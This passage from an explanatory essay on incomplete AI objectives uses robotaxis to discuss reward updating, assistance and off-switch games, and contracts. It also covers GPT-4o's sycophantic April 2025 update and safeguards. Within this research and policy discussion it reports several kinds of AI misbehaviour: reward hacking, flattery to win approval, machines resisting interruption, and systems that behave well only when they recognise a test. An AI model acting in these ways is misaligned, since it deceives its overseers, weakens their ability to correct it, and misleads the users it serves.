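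Forbidding certain actions is a more direct limit. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that employers use rules in place of incentives when they can't measure performance well. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty, because someone must still specify them. This is fair, but some constraints are much easier to specify than a whole reward. A maximum speed, for instance, doesn't have to be converted into minutes or dollars.

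Employers can also divide up the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a firm should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A developer could similarly score the route planner on travel time and use human judgements to train the software that steers and brakes. The division isn't perfect, because the steering and braking software can do little to make the ride comfortable if the planner picks a fast route with 30 speed bumps.

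Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, shows that firms do best to hire managers who already care, even excessively, about whatever the firm measures badly. The firm can then pay them generously for what it measures well and rely on their own preferences to keep them from neglecting the rest. A developer could similarly train a car first on recordings of unusually considerate drivers and then reward it for short trips. But further training can erase what a car learned earlier, so the developer would still need something like Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty to keep the car considerate.

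### Updating the measure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is for a person to check the current state at regular intervals and either give the machine a new reward or switch it off. The new reward should include the goods that currently add the most value per unit of resource. In the speed and comfort example, an extra unit of speed is initially worth three times as much as an extra unit of comfort, so the person rewards speed. Once there are five units of each, an extra unit of either is worth the same, and the person switches the machine off.

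The checks have to be frequent enough. If the car gains three units of speed between checks, it goes from one to four, where a little more speed is still worth the lost comfort. By the next check it has overshot to seven, and value has fallen from 4.45 to 4.38. The theorem therefore limits how fast the machine may change the world between checks. It also assumes that the machine is efficient, meaning it gives up comfort only when it uses the resources for speed. Without that assumption, a machine could destroy a great deal of comfort for a tiny gain in speed, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

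They also consider a machine that leaves every omitted good unchanged. Any rise in its reward is then a real improvement, but it may have little room to improve. If all ten available units are in use, one for speed and nine for comfort, the car can't speed up without reducing comfort. A designer would also have to make the car protect goods that are missing from its reward, perhaps because nobody thought of them. Combining this restriction with regular updates leads to the best possible outcome in the model, but it requires the difficult assumptions of both.

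*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human feedback to correct a faulty proxy reward. Under the paper's assumptions, the best policy for the corrected reward can't be worse than the reference policy. The guarantee is modest, but if the reference policy was ordinary human driving, it would have ruled out the cars that wouldn't merge.

For a robotaxi company, the main drawback of updating the reward is the time it takes. The company might need a month of ratings and surveys to tell whether a new reward has left passengers better off. During that month, it should change the software only as much as it could tolerate if the change turned out to be bad. Each new reward also produces a new policy, which needs its own safety tests. A company with 3,000 cars could try the new policy on 100 of them first. This would limit the damage from a mistake, but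 collecting the same number of ratings would take 30 times as long as with the whole fleet.

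## What the car example implies for other complex systems

A car can only steer, brake and accelerate, and most trips last less than an hour. AI systems that write software, give advice or handle money can act in many more ways, and some of their effects take years to appear. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook that listed an automated taxi's goals in 1995, thinks it is a mistake to write down a fixed objective for such systems.

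Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this approach the "standard model" of AI: people define an objective, and the machine works out how to achieve it. That suits the board game Go, where the rules define winning exactly. Outside such settings, he argues, people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine will pursue whatever they did specify. It may also try to prevent interruptions, which would keep it from reaching its objective.

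The car research supports the first half of this argument well, since even specialists wrote reward functions that ranked crashing above staying parked. It barely tests the second half, because a policy that only steers and brakes cannot stop engineers from changing its software.

Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes an alternative, a machine whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences but which starts out unsure what they are. It should learn about them from what people do, including their choices, commands, requests and even inaction.

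### A car that is unsure what its passenger wants

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) formalized this idea as a game, now called an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the formula for it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible formula and updates those probabilities as it observes the person's actions. Unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the person can deliberately teach the robot, and the robot can ask questions.

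Suppose a car could save a few minutes by taking a winding back road. Its software estimates a 70% chance that the passenger is in a hurry and a 30% chance that they get carsick easily.

| Car's choice | Value if in a hurry | Value if carsick | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the main road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the back road | 4 | −6 | 1.0 |
| Suggest the back road and let the passenger refuse | 4 | 0 | 2.8 |

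A car with a fixed reward equal to the average would take the back road without asking. In the assistance game, asking is worth 1.8 points more because the passenger has information the car lacks. A refusal also helps on later trips. If passengers give the wrong answer one time in ten, a refusal lowers the probability that the passenger is in a hurry from 70% to about 21%.

The same reasoning applies to switching a machine off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that a robot never does worse by letting a rational person stop it. It does strictly better if its plan might be good or bad for that person, so it needs no separate instruction to accept being switched off.

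People can also teach a robot what they value by doing something slightly worse than their best. In an example from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a person makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the person and a staple 0.49. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips. But the robot might then make 90 more, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would be worth 50. If the person makes one of each instead, those two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each.

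Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give efficient methods for choosing strategies when a person and an assistant interact repeatedly, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In the long run, these methods guarantee about 63% of the value that the best pair of strategies would have achieved. The researchers also prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. This is a worst-case limit, so the methods may do much better on particular tasks.

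In the largest practical test so far, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (*AssistanceZero*, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plans. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Working with a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that imitated one. When a player removed a misplaced block, the assistant often removed similar ones.

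The result shows that the method can handle an enormous number of possible goals. But every goal was an arrangement of blocks, and the researchers could score each action exactly. A passenger's wishes have no standard format, so a designer would still have to choose which ones the car can infer, as with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

### People who make mistakes, disagree or change

In the back-road example, asking is still the best choice if passengers answer wrongly one time in ten. But if the software assigns a 99% probability to the passenger being in a hurry, taking the back road without asking averages 3.90, while asking someone who errs one time in 50 averages 3.88, so the car would no longer ask. That is reasonable if the 99% is justified, but if it is a mistake, the car fails to consult the one person who could correct it.

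*The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which clearly shouldn't let the child switch it off. Knowing when to ignore a passenger requires a good model of how people make mistakes. Russell notes that a machine watching someone lose at chess might conclude that they wanted to lose. Similarly, a driver who misses an exit probably didn't prefer the longer route.

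*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how a robot can become impossible to correct. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, the shape the person wants needs a block at the side, while the other shape could take its next block at the side or on top. If the robot initially gives the wanted shape probability b, a block at the side raises this to at most 2b/(1 + b). A probability of 20% rises to at most 33%, so the robot builds the wrong shape whatever the person does.

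The researchers have the robot assume that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. A block at the side then clearly indicates the shape the person wants. The researchers prove that this works for a special class of games in which one move can show what the person wants. Many everyday actions are less informative. For example, a passenger who says nothing during a rough ride may be content, asleep or too polite to complain.

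*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds cases where telling the human more, or telling the machine less, gives the machine a reason to defer to the human less often.

Several people who disagree are harder to help than one. Suppose three passengers share a robotaxi, and a fast ride is worth 2 points to one of them but −1.5 points to each of the others. The total is −1, so the car should drive gently. If the first passenger claims that speed is worth 4 points, the total becomes 1 and the car speeds up. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to games in which a machine assists several people. It studies whether people exaggerate less when they have to demonstrate their preferences through choices that require them to give something up. This might help with passengers, but a pedestrian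 has no chance to demonstrate preferences to the car.

A system that learns from people can also change what they want. Suppose a nervous rider would give −1 point to each of the first ten fast rides, then get used to them and give 1 point to each of the next 90. Gentle rides always get 0. A car that maximised the rider's total points over those 100 rides would drive fast from the start and score 80. A car that followed the rider's original preferences would always drive gently, even if the rider would later have been glad to get over the fear.

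*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count. All eight either encouraged influence the person might not want or were so cautious that the best action was often to do nothing. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

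These objections mean that an assistance game replaces writing down an objective with modelling people, which may be just as hard to do completely. They aren't a reason to return to a fixed reward, which has the same difficulties and gives the system no way to learn from a refusal.

### Goals that are easy to measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) distinguishes goals by how easily people can measure success. Persuading people is much easier than helping them find out what is true, and reducing reported crime is much easier than preventing crime. When results are quick and measurable, a machine can try many strategies and keep the ones that work. It can't use trial and error in the same way to help someone decide how to vote, because nobody can measure whether the vote led to the kind of society that person wanted.

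Christiano argues that machine learning widens this gap because it can search through far more strategies than people could try. He expects people to notice and improve failing proxies for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for them to keep up. Companies might then earn more by manipulating customers, and police might make people feel safer by hiding failures.

Even broad measures, such as a passenger's star rating for a whole ride or a person's reported satisfaction with their whole life, can be easy for a persuasive system to raise without improving the ride or the life. A chatbot communicates only in words, so unlike a car that only steers and brakes, it can gain approval through flattery as easily as through help.

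It is somewhat reassuring that people usually notice absurd results and change the problem. When the mathematician George Dantzig used an early computer to plan his diet, the first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar, and he rejected it. Christiano's scenario, however, concerns results that look good. He is describing what failure could look like, not predicting it. In the comments on his post, he writes that his median expectation is that people will solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

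### How contracts work despite their gaps

People have long delegated work without complete instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare reward functions to incomplete contracts. They ask why a worker hired to carry boxes walks around a vase that the contract never mentions. A worker who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job or a good reputation, or feel ashamed. Courts and social norms supply the missing terms, and both sides know this when they agree to the contract. Similarly, a taxi driver whose passenger says "the airport, quickly" knows not to drive on the pavement.

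A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its path. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that designers will have to give AI systems a way to consult outside norms, rather than a fixed list of values, because the right action depends on the setting. Breaking the vase may be fine if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this reasoning to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to assign each one a reward in advance.

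The comparison is imperfect because a person who breaks a norm bears some of the consequences, whereas the company pays a robotaxi's fine. The company then has to change the software in response, which may alter the car's behavior in unintended ways. Courts also fill gaps after a dispute, by which time a fleet may have repeated the same mistake thousands of times.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider the economists' solution of selling the firm to the agent, who then has a stake in all the consequences. For AI, this would mean adding broad outcomes to the reward. For example, a system that labels photographs on a social network could also gain reward when the network grows and lose reward when it gets bad publicity. Such a reward would cover harms that nobody listed, but it would be noisy and delayed, the same problems that make it hard for a car to learn from a company's reputation.

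### ChatGPT's flattering update

The clearest case of a broad approval signal going wrong is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25, changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

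*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

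For example, suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If approval has a weight of 20%, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If another change also favours pleasing replies and raises approval's effective weight to 40%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Testing either change separately would not reveal the problem.

None of OpenAI's release tests tracked flattery. The automated test results looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user data and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to let concerns about behaviour block future releases even when the numbers look good.

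This is OpenAI's early assessment, and the company didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes. The case does show that using the same kind of approval for training and testing is risky. If users like flattery, a model that learned to flatter them in training will also score well on the test. The case doesn't show that user ratings are useless, since OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

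People also differ in what they approve of. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* notes that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that a single default couldn't suit them all. Some people want encouragement where others want criticism, and the same person may want each at different times.

### Written specifications and rubrics

Developers can instead describe good behaviour in ordinary language and have an AI model grade replies against the description. OpenAI wrote a document called the Model Spec for this purpose and considers agreement with it when choosing reward signals. A rubric is a more specific description that gives points for each thing a good answer should do.

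For example, suppose someone with three months of savings asks a chatbot about quitting a job to start a business. A rubric might give 4 points for mentioning the savings, 3 for asking about health insurance and 2 for clarity, and deduct 5 for unfounded praise. A clear, flattering reply that ignores both savings and insurance would score −3, while a clear, candid reply that covers both could score 9. People can read and argue about this reward, unlike a neural network's score.

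However, a rubric is still a weighted sum, and it can penalize flattery only if its author thought to include it. A chatbot could also earn full marks for a reply that hides the warning about savings in its last line. The grading model might miss this, just as the Waymo Critic might miss a fault in the driving software it checks.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to grade AI assistants that is harder to cheat. The assistant would help a simulated user with a task, and a separate model with a full description of the task would judge the result. Persuading the user that a failed job had succeeded would not raise the assistant's grade. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge. The researchers only outline this proposal, and it works best for tasks where someone can describe success in advance.

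A written rule must also affect training and testing. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery when the company released the April update, but the reward signals favoured flattery and the release tests didn't measure it. Similarly, a car company that publishes a rule about school buses still has to check how its cars behave near them.

### What robotaxi companies do instead

An engineer could reply that much of this worry is misplaced. Nobody has written a complete reward function for driving, but Waymo's driverless cars carry paying passengers every day and have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The company relies on several safeguards rather than one perfect formula. It limits where the cars drive, checks planned paths with a separate system, simulates rare events and lets cars request help from remote staff. Regulators can demand changes or stop the service, and the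 company keeps revising its software.

These safeguards sometimes fail too, as Waymo's trouble with school buses showed. But the system as a whole can tolerate mistakes in any one part, including the reward function. The safeguards serve some of the same functions that courts and customs serve for contracts.

The car example is strong evidence that a system can be useful without a complete objective. It is weaker evidence about other systems, because each of the car's safeguards relies on some feature of driving.

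| Safeguard | What makes it work for a robotaxi | A harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on operation | A company can keep its cars on streets it has studied | A software agent with internet access can reach systems its developer never considered |
| Separate safety check | Physics gives a car's stopping distance | No formula determines whether personal advice is harmful |
| Remote staff | A car can often stop and wait for an answer | Losses may grow while a trading program waits |
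| Simulation | Vehicles obey known physical laws | Nobody can accurately simulate how years of advice affect someone's life |
| Regulators | Crashes and traffic violations leave evidence | A user may never discover that the advice was bad |
| Revision | Many faults appear within weeks | The harm may be permanent, or appear only after many more updates |

Developers can recreate some of these conditions elsewhere. They can run a programming agent on an isolated computer, limit its spending, and have it propose changes that a person must approve. This makes the agent's possible actions closer to a car's, although the agent saves less time if a person must approve every step. Even a robotaxi doesn't always have a safe way to stop, as when a Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

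Slow results are harder to deal with. Suppose a company wants an AI tutor to teach things that students still remember a year later. If it updates the tutor every month, it will have released 12 newer versions before it gets the first result. It will be tempted to use quiz scores or students' ratings in the meantime, which brings back Christiano's problem. The same difficulty applies to cars where their effects are slow or spread out. The success of robotaxis shows that companies can manage crashes and arrivals, but it doesn't show that they have dealt with congestion, road wear or effects on local shops.

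Irreversible errors are the hardest case. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, says he wishes AI safety were like car safety. Carmakers crash-test cars and try new models where there is little traffic. If they miss a fault, the worst result is usually a few accidents and a recall. A death can't be undone, but the industry can learn from it, as Uber did when it removed its one-second braking delay after the crash in Tempe.

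A developer can't rely on learning from failures if a single one could harm millions of people. To show with 95% confidence that such a failure happens less than once in a million uses, the developer would need three million uses without a failure, by the rule of three. These could be simulated, but the results would count only if the system behaves the same way in simulation as in the real world.

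Karnofsky doubts that very capable systems would behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use. A system that could recognise a test might behave well only while someone was checking, and good behaviour under supervision might not continue once the system had real power. An example of the first problem is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which the company programmed to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. People designed that deception, and a driving policy has no obvious reason to develop one by itself. The comparison with car safety therefore holds best for systems that can't tell a test from ordinary use or would gain nothing by acting differently.

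### Publishing the reward

If developers keep revising an incomplete objective, other people need to know what it is. In 2022 Gilbert, who sketched proxies for a car's effects on pollution and roads, and several colleagues proposed that developers publish "reward reports". Each would state what a system optimises, why its designers chose that goal, what they assumed and how they would check the system's effects. Developers would update the report whenever the system or its measured effects changed. The proposal includes sample reports for a chatbot, a film recommender, a game-playing program and a traffic controller.

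A reward report for the April update to ChatGPT would have recorded the new signal from user ratings, and an outsider might have asked whether anyone was testing for flattery. A report for Waymo could list what the Critic evaluates, how heavily it weighs harsh braking, and whether staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of the bus's way. City officials and parents could then object to a choice before a car acted on it.

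Publishing a system's objective would not reveal an interaction that the developer hadn't noticed. Waymo's problem with school buses began when an August release changed how its cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and a report that listed only the rules and their weights might not have changed. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep the details private, and a chatbot's users could exploit some of those details. A regulator could reduce the last two problems by reading the full report in confidence and publishing a shorter version, but it would need staff who could tell when a software update had changed the objective in practice.
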